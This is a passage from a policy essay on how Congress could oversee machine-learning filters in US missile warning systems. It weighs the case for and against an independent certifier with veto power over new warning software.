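In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argues that Congress has become too deferential to the military on nuclear weapons. He wants more public hearings, more advice from outside the nuclear establishment, and more debate about what the weapons are for. His main examples are expensive weapons programmes, and he doesn't propose a certifier for software.

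Some of the obstacles he describes would also affect oversight of missile warning. Few members of Congress take an active interest in nuclear policy. Staff in a House member's own office can't hold the clearance for the most restricted intelligence, so they often miss committee briefings. The Senate now allows one such clearance per office. A member who wanted to question the approval of a new infrared filter might have no personal adviser cleared to read about it.

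Late information also hampers oversight. In April 2025 GAO completed a classified report on the transition from the Minuteman III missile to its replacement, Sentinel. The public version appeared on 10 September, when the House committee had finished its work on the annual defence bill and the bill was close to passing the full House. Members without access to the classified report therefore could not use its findings when the committee made its decisions. Garamendi doesn't accuse anyone of delaying the public version on purpose.

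Garamendi also describes an imbalance in lobbying. Citing research by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, he reports that the 11 main Sentinel contractors spent $226 million on lobbying over four election cycles. That figure covers all the companies' lobbying, so it doesn't show how much went towards Sentinel. His point that nobody earns comparable money from arms reductions is still fair, and it probably applies to software testing too, because a company can profit from selling a new warning system but few profit from a decision to reject one.

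Congress controls the money, so it could forbid spending on the operational use of a learned filter until a named independent body had found it acceptable. That would give an advisory body something close to a veto without creating a large new agency. Congress could not easily keep the decision for itself, however. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule an executive decision, and the same reasoning would prevent a committee from approving each software release.

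Members of Congress are also poor judges of technical evidence, but they can judge well whether anyone has gathered it. Before funding a new filter, they could ask who had tested it on data the developer had never seen, what those testers had recommended, and who had overruled them. They would also have to check the answers, since an agency can meet a condition without solving the problem behind it, as the Air Force did when it combined NORAD's computer programmes.

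### Objections to a certifier with a veto

Congress could go further than any of these plans by creating a permanent certifier outside the Department, with cleared staff and the power to keep new missile warning software out of service. Opponents could object that this would put secrets at risk, cause delay, interfere with military command, take experts from more useful work and encourage too much trust in the software.

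Slow certification could do harm. If the certifier took six months to examine a filter that the developer retrained every six months, each version would be out of date when crews received it. An enemy might also introduce a new missile in the meantime. The NRC's Limerick review took more than three years. Even supporters of limits on military AI care about speed; Slotkin begins her summary by calling for the Department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale".

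A certifier could do some of the work in advance by approving the training data and the test plan before the developer trained a new version. Crews could run the new filter beside the old one during the review without relying on it. For emergencies, the law could let the Secretary of Defense put a version into service for 90 days if he explained his reasons to the certifier and to Congress. The Department might use this exception routinely, so Congress would need to know how often it did. Some delay would remain, and it would occasionally leave the country with worse warning. But rushed changes can fail too, as NORAD's software change did in June 1980.

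The objection about command is partly constitutional. The president commands the armed forces, and the commander of STRATCOM is responsible for the nuclear forces and the health of NC3. If an outside official rejected new software and the old software then missed an attack, the official and the commander could each blame the other. Garamendi cites an 1866 concurring opinion in which Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may pass laws needed for war, except those that interfere with the command of forces and the conduct of campaigns. A concurring opinion doesn't bind later courts, but a president would probably make the same argument.

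The certifier's powers would therefore need clear limits. Deciding in peacetime whether a new version met published or classified standards would resemble the existing rules on testing and buying weapons, but switching off a working warning system during a crisis would come close to exercising command. Commanders would still decide how to use the system and whether to believe a particular warning, much as British commanders remain responsible for the risks of flying approved aircraft. A president could be allowed to override a refusal if he did so in writing and told a few cleared members of Congress.

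A shortage of experts may be a harder problem than command. The best people to judge a learned missile filter are often those who could build a better one. Moving them to a certifier might slow work to reduce errors, but a certifier that failed to recruit them would have to trust the developer's explanations. The federation's plan avoids some of this competition for experts because it uses specialists the Department already employs, although they would be less independent.

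A certifier could manage with fewer experts by concentrating on the software that decides which signals to discard and how to combine sensor data. Most of NC3's roughly 250 systems don't need a specialist in neural networks. The certifier could also borrow scientists for a year or two, as a temporary review commission does, and bar them from judging their own work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wanted the failsafe review to draw on private companies and the scientific community as well as government. These measures would reduce the shortage of experts, but if the certifier still couldn't find enough competent staff, limiting which systems could use AI would be safer than approving AI systems after a superficial review.

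Even a certifier with excellent staff could create false assurance. A president who hears that an independent body has certified the warning system may doubt it less during a crisis, and crews may check its output less carefully. A certificate might also encourage the Department to use a filter in untested situations. Saltini and Pan make this criticism of the promise to keep humans in the loop, but it applies equally to certificates, including those STRATCOM issues now.

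The certifier could limit the danger by stating exactly what it had approved. The certificate could list the conditions testers could not reproduce, such as a large attack with decoys or the loss of several satellites, and could expire when the developer retrained the model. Crews could practise with a mix of convincing false tracks and simulated real ones to learn when to distrust the filter without dismissing every warning. Test data caused a false alarm in 1979, so these exercises would have to run on a system completely separate from the live one.
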